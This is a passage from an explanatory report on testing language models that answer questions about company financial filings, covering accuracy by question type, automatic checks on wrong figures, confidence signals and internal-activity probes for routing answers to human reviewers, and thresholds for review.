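| Table layout | One simple table; layered headings; several tables |
| Company size, by float | $700 million or more; $75 million to $700 million; less |
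| Sector | Banks; insurers; property; other |
| Period | Latest year; an earlier year; several years |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers list the factors that could affect accuracy, list the ones they tested, and explain any difference. A firm whose test had no questions about small companies would then have to disclose that gap.

For each group, the report should give the number of questions, the results and an interval. Here is part of such a report for an invented system. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so declining a question lowers it.

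| Steps | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy, % | 95% interval, % | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 460 | 437 | 14 | 9 | 95 | 93 to 97 | 3 |
| Two | 300 | 270 | 21 | 9 | 90 | 86 to 93 | 9 |
| Three or more | 150 | 120 | 18 | 12 | 80 | 73 to 86 | 14 |

Serious errors are those that could change a decision, such as a profit reported as a loss or millions reported as thousands. On the test as a whole, accuracy is 90.9%, with 29 serious errors per 1,000 questions. If 20% of a firm's questions take one step, 40% take two and 40% take more, accuracy falls only to 87%, but serious errors rise to 51 per 1,000. A firm that looked only at accuracy would underestimate the added risk.

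The number of declined questions also needs careful interpretation, because declining is a fault when the filing contains the answer but correct when it doesn't. Nandula separately reports results for the 125 questions whose answers were not in the filing. The ten main models correctly answered "not found" to between 97 and all 125 of them.

Asking each question several times shows whether the errors are predictable. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times and noted that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. Scores by question type are most useful for the first agent, because its user can learn which questions to avoid.

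Nandula's study comes close to this standard. It gives results for equal groups defined by content, with intervals, error types and correct refusals. But it covers only large companies and one run per setup, and Nandula planned a manual review of the error types but did not carry it out.

A changed model needs a new test. Mitchell and colleagues compare two versions of a tool that detects abusive comments. The earlier version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the later one treated different groups more equally. Changing a model's settings can also affect accuracy. When Nandula turned on reasoning, four models gained 6 to 12 points, but Qwen3.5-9B fell from 82.7% to 74.6%. It reached its output length limit on 180 questions, and 88 of those attempts produced no readable answer.

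The AI judge that grades the answers can change too. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organizations, warns that a provider may withdraw the judge model, making the test unusable. If that happens, regrading the saved answers with the replacement judge keeps old and new scores comparable.

### Objections and replies

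Reporting accuracy separately for each of the six factors suggested above requires only 20 groups. Reporting every combination of factors would require 1,296 (4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3), or almost 600,000 questions at 460 per group. When factors are reported separately, every question belongs to one group under each factor, so 1,840 well-balanced questions would put at least 460 in every group. A firm could add one or two combinations it has reason to worry about, such as long questions with mixed evidence.

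The more groups a report has, the more likely it is that one will look unusual by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. On Nandula's prose questions, gpt-oss-20b led the other model by 15 points. If the two models were equally good at every type of question, a gap that large would appear on the prose questions in about one test in 70, but in at least one of the seven groups in about one test in ten. A firm that wants to choose gpt-oss-20b for its lead on prose questions should first test both models on new ones.

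Nandula uses the Holm correction to guard against false alarms in the study's main comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the strongest result must have no more than a 0.25% (0.05/20) probability of arising by chance. The next strongest must meet 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The correction also makes real but modest differences harder to confirm.

Writing 1,840 questions would also cost about $3,700 at the roughly $2 per question that Chen and colleagues paid, or about $47,000 at the $25.66 that Bigeard and colleagues estimate for an expert to answer one harder question. Natural samples would cost even more, because the hardest questions are rare. In the pilot by Zhang and colleagues, only 8 of the 300 recoverable figures needed the most complex reasoning. At that rate, testers would have to go through about 17,000 figures to find 460 that complex. They should instead deliberately look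 for rare types, then weight the results to correct the mix.

Automatic answer keys can reduce the work of preparing lookup questions. Nandula took the answers from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in their filings. The questions still needed checking. An AI assistant approved only 87 of 100 in its first review and 76 in its second, mostly rejecting questions for unclear wording. After revisions, it approved 98 in the fourth review.

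The hardest objection to answer is that a question's group may not be known when it arrives. The company's size and sector are easy to look up, but the number of steps may not be clear until someone has solved the problem. Counting the steps in the model's own calculation is unreliable, because a calculation based on a misreading of the question may leave some out. In the Mohawk Commons example, GPT-4.1's wrong answer took one step and used only text, while the correct calculation takes three steps and needs a table. Classifying the question by the model's answer would have put it in one of the easier groups.

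Testers can allow for this by having the system label the test questions the same way it will label real ones, then reporting accuracy by those labels as well as by the true ones. The group labeled "one step" would then include some longer questions that the system misread, and the group's accuracy would show how far users can rely on that label.

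## Which automatic checks catch a wrong figure?

Different automatic checks catch different mistakes, but most accept a number that the model copied correctly from the wrong place. In published tests, the safest check independently identifies the figures and formula the question needs and compares the answer with the machine-readable data that companies file. This check also rejects some correct answers.

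Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use Apple's income statement as an example. It gives these operating expenses, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Research and development | Sales and administration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34,550 | 27,601 | 62,151 |
| 2024 | 31,370 | 26,097 | 57,467 |
| 2023 | 29,915 | 24,932 | 54,847 |

Apple's operating expenses grew by 8.2% in fiscal 2025 (62,151 / 57,467 − 1). If a model asked for this growth rate takes each figure from one year too early, it calculates 57,467 / 54,847 − 1 and answers 4.8%.

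| Check | Verdict on 4.8% | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the calculation | Pass | The arithmetic is right |
| Source check | Pass | Both totals are on the cited page |
| Accounting identities | Pass | The two expenses add up to the total in every year |
| Filed data, matching the number only | Pass | Apple filed both totals |
| Filed data, matching the year in the question | Fail | The 2025 total is 62,151, which gives 8.2% |
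| Second model | Uncertain | The model has to notice the year |

### Re-running the calculation

Redoing the calculation in code catches arithmetic errors. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini answered 96 single-step FinQA questions twice, listing its inputs, operation and result each time. The model's own result was right in 159 of the 192 answers, compared with 170 when a program recalculated the results from the model's inputs. Recalculation can't correct the rest, because the program repeats any wrong input or operation.

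Small models benefit most from automatic checks. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) found in *FinVeriQA* that Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 financial calculations right on its own, while GPT-5 got 49 of 50 right.

Arithmetic that fails when re-run is strong evidence that an answer is wrong, but such failures are rare. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) tests several checks on 1,617 answers that gave a figure. The arithmetic the model wrote out failed in about 22 of them, and 20 of those were wrong. A system could safely block such answers without asking a person, but doing so would stop only 4% of the wrong ones.

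### Checking figures against the cited page

The same experiment, from July 2026, also measures a simple source check. It uses answers that come with the FinanceBench questions. People had marked 2,400 answers from 16 model setups as correct, incorrect or refused, and 1,617 of these contained a figure. The check withheld an answer if its figure did not appear on the page that FinanceBench lists as evidence. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

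| | Served | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 764 | 348 | 1,112 |
| Wrong answers | 215 | 290 | 505 |
| Total | 979 | 638 | 1,617 |

The check withheld 57.4% of the wrong answers. Accuracy among the answers served rose from 68.8% to 78.0%, while coverage fell to 60.5%. More than half of the withheld answers were right, largely because a calculated figure, such as a ratio, usually doesn't appear in the filing.

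Tesseract Academy ran the experiment and published the results and code on its own website. The test probably favors the check, because FinanceBench's annotators had already marked the right page. In everyday use, the system has only the page the model cites, so a figure copied from the wrong page will pass.

False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as models improve. In a setup that got 78% of its answers wrong, 93% of the flagged answers were wrong. In a setup that got 11% wrong, only 21% of the flagged answers were wrong, so a person reviewing them would find that about four in five were correct.

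The check caught only 3.6% of wrong answers when it searched the whole filing instead of just the evidence page. A typical filing contains 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page, so a wrong figure is likely to match a number in the filing by chance.

Tesseract Academy also tried to reduce false alarms by accepting any figure that simple arithmetic could produce from the cited numbers. This let through 629 of the 638 flagged answers. A page with 69 numbers has 2,346 pairs, so some sum, difference or ratio will match almost any figure.

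A better approach is to check a calculation's inputs instead of its result. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that each input, with its sign, must appear in the exact cell or phrase the model cites. Of the 192 answers, 154 passed, and about 92% of those had the right result, compared with 89% of all 192. The gain is small partly because ten of the passing answers had well-supported inputs but still gave the wrong result.

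The rule did stop all 27 answers that had the right result but cited evidence that didn't support it. Without the rule, a reviewer would open the cited page and not find the figure's source there.

### Right digits, wrong meaning

A check that compares only digits cannot distinguish between two cells that contain the same number. One FinQA question is about Intel's cumulative share return relative to a technology index in 2010. The index stood at 191 in both 2010 and 2011, so an answer that cites the 2011 index value by mistake still passes the check.

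More often, the number is in the filing but describes something else. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about US filings, then checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether the agent had described it correctly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave $7,832 million as Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year at the end of fiscal 2026, but that figure came from the first-quarter report, and the year-end amount was $9,227 million. Claude Opus 5.5 reported $542 in a table of JPMorgan executives' deferred pay as $0.54 million.

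The table shows results as a percentage of the claims that the researchers could check.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and arithmetic match the source, all filings | 99.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Match, but with the wrong meaning: | | | |
| Financial statements | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Investment managers' holdings | 18.2 | 17.3 | 34.3 |

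These errors were uncommon in ordinary financial statements but frequent in reports of investment managers' holdings, where agents often gave one firm's shares as the total for a group. Answers with the wrong meaning made up 68% to 82% of all failing claims, although that range includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. An expert review of a sample found scoring mistakes in both directions but the same overall pattern.

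A source check can also fail because it uses the same faulty text as the model. Rajpurohit and colleagues changed one figure in the evidence supplied to a model. Checking the answers against the altered evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking them against the original passage caught 77%. They call the 77% an upper bound; a working system would first have to find the right passage. If software misreads a digit when converting a filing to text, the check therefore needs to use the filing itself.

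Their own system made a worse mistake in a live test. It answered a question about NVIDIA's revenue with sample figures from AMD, and its check passed every number because each one matched the notes the model had received.

### Testing accounting identities

Some figures in a set of accounts must agree. For example, assets equal liabilities plus equity, and the cash balance at the end of the cash flow statement must match the one on the balance sheet. A program can test these relationships without access to the question.

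Checking that a table's figures add up is a good way to find damage to the table. In the Larkfield example, conversion software skipped an empty cell and moved the 2024 restructuring charge of $96 million into 2025. The 2025 column then gives 5,000 − 3,150 − 1,300 − 96 = 454, which doesn't match the reported operating income of 550. But if the table is intact and the model reads the wrong year or uses the wrong formula, the figures still add up and the check misses the error.

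*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, May 2026) measured how many errors these tests catch. It took the accounts of 43 large US companies and made 1,942 faulty copies, each with one figure changed, usually by 0.5% to 20%. A program that tested 15 relationships between figures found 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered sets. It found every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of errors in sums within a statement and 14% of those in comparisons between years.

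The program misses more errors when it allows for rounding. It found 38.6% of the errors with a tolerance of 1% and 21.5% with a tolerance of 5%.

Adding more rules did not help. With 30 rules, the program found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. The test uses shortened statements that leave out some lines, so the visible items often don't add up to the total. For example, Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory come to $18.2 billion, while its current assets are $35.0 billion. A rule is safe to use only if the program knows that the statement includes every line.

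### Comparing with the figures companies file as data

US companies file their financial statements in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with its accounting concept, period and unit. A checker can use these labels to look up "Apple, total operating expenses, fiscal 2025" without reading the table. FinGPT's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* describes a tool that looks up each number in an answer this way and shows the user the filed value.

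VeriFin also checks the formula. A language model first proposes the measure, period, inputs and formula needed to answer the question. The system then looks up the inputs in the XBRL data and accepts a formula only if it comes from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. It calculates the result and compares it with the answer, allowing only for rounding. If it can't find an input or a formula, it makes no decision.

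Hall and colleagues tested the system on six models' answers to three question sets. It accepted no answer that the researchers knew to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The table shows how the system handled right answers from two of the models. XBRLFiling is the researchers' own question set, and TAT-DQA is another test on financial reports.

| Model and question set | Questions | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | No decision |
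|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, FinanceBench | 67 | 34 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5, TAT-DQA | 403 | 282 | 28 | 80 |
| Qwen3-30B, XBRLFiling | 600 | 304 | 63 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B, FinanceBench | 67 | 24 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen3-30B, TAT-DQA | 403 | 196 | 73 | 82 |

GPT-5.5 got only three of the XBRLFiling questions wrong. The check rejected all three wrong answers, but it also rejected 37 right ones, so a person reviewing the rejected answers would find an error in only about one in 13. Qwen3-30B made about 230 errors on the same questions, and most of its rejected answers were wrong.

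The system accepted no wrong answers, but that record is uncertain. With only 34 accepted answers for GPT-5.5 on FinanceBench, the true share of wrong ones could be as high as 10%. XBRLFiling also suits the method unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the same calculation rules in the filings that the system consults. The system's list of definitions includes 19 written specifically for FinanceBench.

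The check can misinterpret a question, as a model can. It rejected one correct answer about fiscal 2025 because it compared the answer with fiscal 2026 figures, and another because it mixed up the value of equipment before and after depreciation.

The filed data can be wrong or missing too. For *FINAUDITING*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,545 official error messages about the XBRL filings of 372 companies from 2020 to 2024. The errors include misplaced concepts, wrong signs and totals that don't add up. Some disclosures have no XBRL labels, including the tables of executives' deferred pay in NumTrace.

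### Asking a second model

A second model that reads the question, the evidence and the answer together could in principle notice any of these mistakes, but its approval is often weak evidence that the answer is right. Hall and colleagues' figures imply that a model judging Qwen3-30B's answers on XBRLFiling accepted 45% of the right ones and 38% of the wrong ones (87 of 232). The judge for GPT-5.5's answers on FinanceBench accepted nearly all of them, including nine of the ten wrong ones.

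Xu and colleagues got better results from Jev, a model that estimates the probability that the evidence supports an answer. With a cutoff of 80%, Jev accepted 146 of their 192 answers, and 142 of those had both the right result and proper support. Their simple rule about cited cells accepted 154, of which 141 met both conditions, only one fewer than with Jev.

They then moved citations to other cells containing the same number. Jev still accepted four of the six citations whose new cell had the wrong meaning, and it rejected two of the six whose new cell was equally valid. The samples are tiny, but they show that the model can misjudge whether a cell has the right meaning, which number matching doesn't check.

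Other studies ask models to find errors in whole documents. Panda gave 14 models a checklist and 105 sets of accounts, 62 of which contained an error. The table shows some of the results.

| Checker | Faulty accounts flagged, % | Correct accounts flagged, % |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5 | 74.4 |
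| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts, so their warnings are of little use for finding errors. Like the program with 30 rules, GPT-4.1 treated missing lines as mistakes, though its arithmetic was usually right. The checklist may have contributed to this because it listed sums without mentioning that some items might be absent, so a better prompt could reduce the false alarms.

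Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also needs adjusting, because many of the planted errors had stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in a table of whole millions. When Panda rounded those figures, the model found 79.0% of the errors and still raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 43 correct sets of accounts, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

Models catch errors better when they can compare a statement with independent records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 real companies' financial statements with invented transactions to go with them. In their samples, it always told faulty statements from sound ones, but it located the faulty entry in only 73.7% of statements with a single error.

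FinED-Bench covers a wider range of mistakes, such as impossible dates, misused terms and growth rates that contradict a table. It contains 973 mostly Chinese documents with 4,123 marked errors. He, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* Each table cell gives the percentage of errors found, then the percentage of flags that were correct.

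| Error | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.8 / 39.2 | 49.8 / 53.2 | 60.6 / 83.3 |
| Financial knowledge | 52.4 / 43.2 | 33.3 / 53.6 | 44.7 / 85.0 |
| Reasoning, including calculation | 57.4 / 28.4 | 22.6 / 40.7 | 44.0 / 84.6 |

GPT-4o found more errors than people did, but most of its flags were wrong. For reasoning errors alone, its results imply about 1,600 false flags, or between one and two per document. In some of these cases, GPT-4o may have found a real error but named the wrong type, which counts as a miss. GPT-4o also wrote the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. The researchers tested GPT-4o in May 2025, and the documents exclude balance sheets and income statements, so the results are only a rough guide to checking company accounts today.

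FinAuditing uses 1,102 problems based on real faults in XBRL filings. When 13 models had to find mislabeled concepts, the best included a correct one among its first 20 suggestions in 12.4% of cases. GPT-4o scored 91.8% when the prompt named two items and asked which of three faults connected them. In the hardest task, models had to extract a reported value and calculate what it should have been, and the best model got 13.9% right. However, FinAuditing limited replies to 512 tokens, and many failures were answers in the wrong format. Every problem contains a known fault, so the test can't measure false alarms.

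### When several models agree

Agreement between models is useful for deciding whether a question has an answer. In FAITH's pilot, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each of 1,124 hidden figures could be recovered, and Zhang and colleagues compared their judgments with experts' labels.

| Models that said yes | Figures | Answerable according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 287 | 276 |
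| Two | 35 | 12 |
| One | 175 | 11 |
| None | 627 | 1 |

When all three models agreed, they were right about 276 of the 287 figures they classified as answerable and 626 of the 627 they classified as unanswerable. A two-to-one vote for answerable was much less reliable, with experts agreeing on only 12 of 35 figures.

These replies show only whether an answer exists. Three models can all correctly report that a table contains enough information and then read the wrong row. In FAITH's main test, which contains only figures that all three labelled answerable, GPT-4.1 got about 9% of the simple lookups wrong. Models can also agree on a wrong value. In the Mohawk Commons example, two of the three gave the same wrong price of $55.9 million, so a majority vote would have approved it.

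## Can a model's confidence show which answers need a person?

A model's confidence can help people decide which answers to check first, but it misses many errors. The hardest to detect are wrong answers that the model gives every time it is asked the same question.

### Four confidence signals

| Signal | How it works | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average or lowest probability the model gave to the pieces of text it wrote | None |
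| The model's own verdict | The model sees its answer again, and the system compares its probabilities for "true" and "false" | One more reading of the question, page and answer |
| Agreement | The model answers again several times, and a program counts the matches | Several more full answers |
| Probe | A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity | Almost none, once trained |

A model internally represents each piece of text it writes as a list of several thousand numbers. To build a probe, Wang averaged these lists over each whole answer and used a weighted sum of the averaged numbers to predict whether the answer was right. Wang fitted the weights using answers already marked right or wrong.

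Researchers compare such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. For example, suppose three right answers have confidence scores of 95, 80 and 70, and two wrong ones have 90 and 60. The right answer has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

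### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Wang tested three small open-weight models on about 6,100 FinQA questions and 1,138 from TAT-QA. Each model answered each question once, then eight more times with some randomness. An answer counted as confident if all eight repeats matched it. The table divides each model's FinQA answers into four groups, in percent.

| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
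|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 19 | 6 | 11 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58 | 14 | 10 | 18 | 19 |

If people checked only the low-confidence answers, they would find about 87% of Llama's errors but would have to review nearly two-thirds of its answers. For Qwen, they would find under 40% of the errors and review less than a fifth of the answers.

Repeated answers probably share errors because every run starts from the same question and page. A model that hasn't learned a formula, or uses a figure from the wrong year, can easily make the same mistake in all nine runs.

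Wang also defined agreement loosely, comparing the repeated answers with the same grading rule that ignores factors of 100 or 1,000. A model that answered $576 in some runs and $576,000 in others would therefore count as confident. A firm that uses agreement as a check should compare units and signs as well as digits.

Even so, agreement was more informative than token probabilities for all three models on both datasets. That fits a 2023 comparison on general questions, cited in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). But agreement was not always the best signal. On FinQA, its AUROC was 0.82 for Llama but only 0.65 for Qwen, lower than the 0.69 for Qwen's assessment of its own answers.

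Asking a different model may reveal errors that asking the same model again would miss. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined agreement within one model with disagreement between models. On two tests outside finance, this raised accuracy by more than 1.5 points when the system answered 90% of the questions. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes, which they don't always do.

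### How often a second run changes the conclusion

Repeated runs on the same source can also give different answers. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two models read 297 earnings call transcripts and the management discussion in 300 quarterly filings. For each document, the models chose a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company. Two readings of the same document led to different views about 10% of the time.

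Averaging three readings made the views a little steadier. A second set of three readings changed the conclusion for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. The spread that Lee and colleagues report implies the rate for filings was about 3% for one model and 11% for the other, so a firm should measure the rate for its own model.

These were investment judgments, and numerical answers may vary more or less, but the study still shows a weakness in using repetition as a check. When another model first summarized each document in a short list of points, the conclusion changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. The summaries tended to keep the headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them.

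If a system summarizes a filing once and then answers eight times from that summary, all eight answers will lack whatever the summary left out. It is more useful to repeat the whole process, including the search and any summary. In the same study, summaries by different models led to the same view for only about 75% of the documents, so repeating the whole process can reveal differences that would be missed by reusing one summary.

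### What a probe adds

Wang's probes were best at finding errors among the confident answers, where the other signals were weakest. The table shows AUROC for those answers alone. The output signals are token probabilities and the model's own verdict.

| Dataset and model | Confident answers tested | Wrong | Best output signal | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 2,503 | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
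| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,085 | 329 | 0.550 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 2,141 | 861 | 0.624 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 459 | 74 | 0.629 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 44 | 0.587 | 0.708 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 434 | 72 | 0.593 | 0.684 |

(Wrong answers make up a larger share here than in everyday use because Wang repeated every wrong answer but only a sample of the right ones.)

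Across both datasets, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.77 and the best output signals 0.55 to 0.63. The probes' advantage is clear on FinQA, but on TAT-QA it could be due to chance for two of the three models.

Part of a probe's score comes from surface features of the text. When Wang trained a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen with random weights, it still scored 0.625 on a sample of FinQA answers. So 0.625 is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

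A probe that used only the question and page, before the model had written anything, scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the confident FinQA answers, so it must detect features of the question that make an error likely. A system could use it to send some questions straight to a person.

The size of the advantage depends on the type of error. These are the results for Qwen's confident FinQA errors, with all the output signals combined into one score.

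| Error | Share of confident errors, % | Output signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right figures, wrong calculation | 38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Missing or wrong figure | 38 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Wrong sign | 11 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Wrong scale | 4 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No answer given | 9 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A source check often misses sign errors and wrong calculations, so the probe could complement it. It is less clear how well the probe detects scale errors, because the grader counted most of them as correct.

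Probes need access to the model's internal activity, so a firm can use one only with a model it runs itself. They also transfer poorly between datasets. A probe trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC and usually did worse than the output signals. This happened even though both datasets consist of questions about company reports, so a firm would probably need to train a probe on its own questions. Wang tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and turned off Qwen's extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for larger or reasoning models.

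### Reviewing 200 answers out of 1,000

Qwen answered 69.9% of the FinQA questions correctly, so 1,000 answers would include about 301 errors. Reviewers who checked 200 answers at random would find about 60 of those errors, or 20%. If they checked the 200 answers that the probe ranks as most suspicious, they would find about 135, or 45%. If they corrected every error they found, accuracy would rise to about 76% with random selection and 83% with the probe.

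The table extends this calculation using Wang's results for other amounts of review.

| Answers reviewed | Errors found with probe | Accuracy of unreviewed answers, % | Accuracy of all answers after correction, % | The same with random review, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 81 | 76 | 78 | 73 |
| 200 | 135 | 79 | 83 | 76 |
| 300 | 175 | 82 | 87 | 79 |

When people review answers in the order the probe ranks them, they find 81 errors in the first 100, 54 in the next 100, and about 40 in the third 100. After 200 reviews, about 166 errors remain among the other 800 answers, so 100 of those picked at random would include about 21. The probe's third 100 includes nearly twice as many. With a perfect signal, the first 200 answers reviewed would all be errors, and correcting them would raise accuracy to 90%.

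Reviewers using the model's own verdict would find about 111 errors in 200 reviews, 24 fewer than with the probe. The verdict is a reasonable substitute if the provider of a hosted model shares token probabilities. For Llama, the two methods caught similar shares of the errors, 38% with the probe and 36% with the model's own verdict.

Because the marking is imperfect, some of the "errors" the probe finds may be correct answers.

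### Confidence in reasoning models

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested more than ten ways of estimating confidence on six open-weight reasoning models. They collected 347,496 answers to medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. They trained most of the methods on ten datasets, including TAT-QA, and tested them on six others, including FinQA, so the results show how well a method works on questions from a new source.

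They measured calibration as well as AUROC. A model is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To calculate the calibration gap, they sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

Here are the FinQA results for two of the models.

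| Method | Qwen3-8B, AUROC | Gap, points | EXAONE-Deep-32B, AUROC | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.500 | 40.3 | 0.577 | 40.0 |
| Token probabilities, best version | 0.544 | 25.2 | 0.673 | 12.9 |
| Small text model that reads the reasoning | 0.650 | 23.6 | 0.696 | 20.3 |
| Best-calibrated method | 0.559 | 6.7 | 0.598 | 6.4 |

Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify its errors. A separate model with only 17 million parameters did better, using the question and Qwen's written reasoning. It also had the highest AUROC across all models and datasets, though the score was modest at 0.672.

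The best-calibrated method, a network that reads the model's internal activity, ranked answers poorly. If a model is right 37% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 37% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. Ranking matters most when a firm has a fixed number of reviewers, and calibration matters when the firm has to decide whether a particular answer is safe enough to use.

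The FinQA scores may understate how well these methods work. The published results imply that only about 37% of Qwen's answers were marked correct, compared with 69.9% in Wang's test of the same model. The two tests used different FinQA questions, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short. Their AI judge may also have rejected percentages when the reference answer was a fraction. If many right answers were marked wrong, even a good confidence signal would score badly.

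Newer models have similar trouble stating their confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions outside finance. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true odds of being right. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe their own behavior accurately, notes that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good answers, can worsen calibration. A chatbot's stated confidence of 95% is therefore a poor reason to skip a check.

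### Coverage and accuracy

Sending more answers to people usually makes the remaining ones more accurate, but it lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers without help. If the system answers C questions correctly and E wrongly out of N, then

coverage = (C + E) / N, and error rate among its answers = E / (C + E).

In the Qwen example, if people review 300 of 1,000 answers, 18% of the other 700 are still wrong. In Wang's results, no amount of review would bring the error rate among unreviewed answers down to 5%, so a firm with that target would need a more accurate model or a better signal of which answers are wrong.

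The right balance depends on what errors cost. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the basic rule to Chow's work in 1970, which weighed the cost of a mistake against the cost of declining to answer. Here, a review is worth paying for if

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review.

Bigeard and colleagues estimate that an expert's answer costs $25.66. At that price, if an error would cost $500, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 5%. This rule requires the model's confidence to be well calibrated, because it compares the probability of error with a threshold.

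### Setting a threshold

A firm can test a model's confidence signal on questions not used to build or tune the system, rather than rely on stated probabilities. These questions should resemble the firm's real ones and have carefully checked answers. The firm runs the system on them, ranks its answers by confidence and counts the errors above each possible cut-off.

The table shows an invented test with 1,000 held-out questions and a target of at most 5% errors among the answers the system gives. The upper bound is the one-sided 95% limit from the Wilson method.

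| Cut-off | Answered | Wrong | Error rate, % | Upper bound, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 18 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 700 | 28 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Loose | 800 | 48 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The medium cut-off seems to meet the 5% target, but its true error rate could easily be higher. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) recommends choosing the loosest cut-off whose upper bound on the error rate meets the target, which here is the strict one. Trying several cut-offs on the same questions makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the firm should confirm its choice on a second held-out set.

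The averages also understate the risk of the extra answers. Moving from the strict cut-off to the medium one adds 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the firm saves 100 reviews but takes on errors that cost as much as 200.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines these costs in one score:

U = ((1 − τ)C − τE) / N,

where τ is the accuracy an answer needs to be worth giving. An error that costs 20 reviews corresponds to τ = 0.95. The score is then 0.012 for the strict cut-off, 0.007 for the medium one and −0.008 for the loose one. Sending every question to a person scores zero, so the loose cut-off is worse than not using the system's answers at all.

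A single cut-off can still let through too many errors on one kind of question. Suppose the 600 answers above the strict cut-off include 500 to short questions, with 6 errors, and 100 to long ones, with 12. The error rate is 3% overall, but 1.2% for short questions and 12% for long ones. The firm could keep the strict cut-off for short questions and send all the long ones to a person until it has enough test results to set a separate cut-off for them.

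## How should people check the answers, and what do regulators expect?

A person should check an answer when the loss the check is expected to prevent is greater than the cost of checking. Reviewers miss some errors, so the calculation has to include how often they catch a wrong figure. Financial regulators generally expect firms to supervise their use of AI, but much of their specific advice on language models is not binding. None appears to ask for accuracy figures by question type.

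### How accurate people are

Chen and colleagues paid two finance professionals $2 per question to answer a sample of FinQA questions. They paid the same rate to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money.

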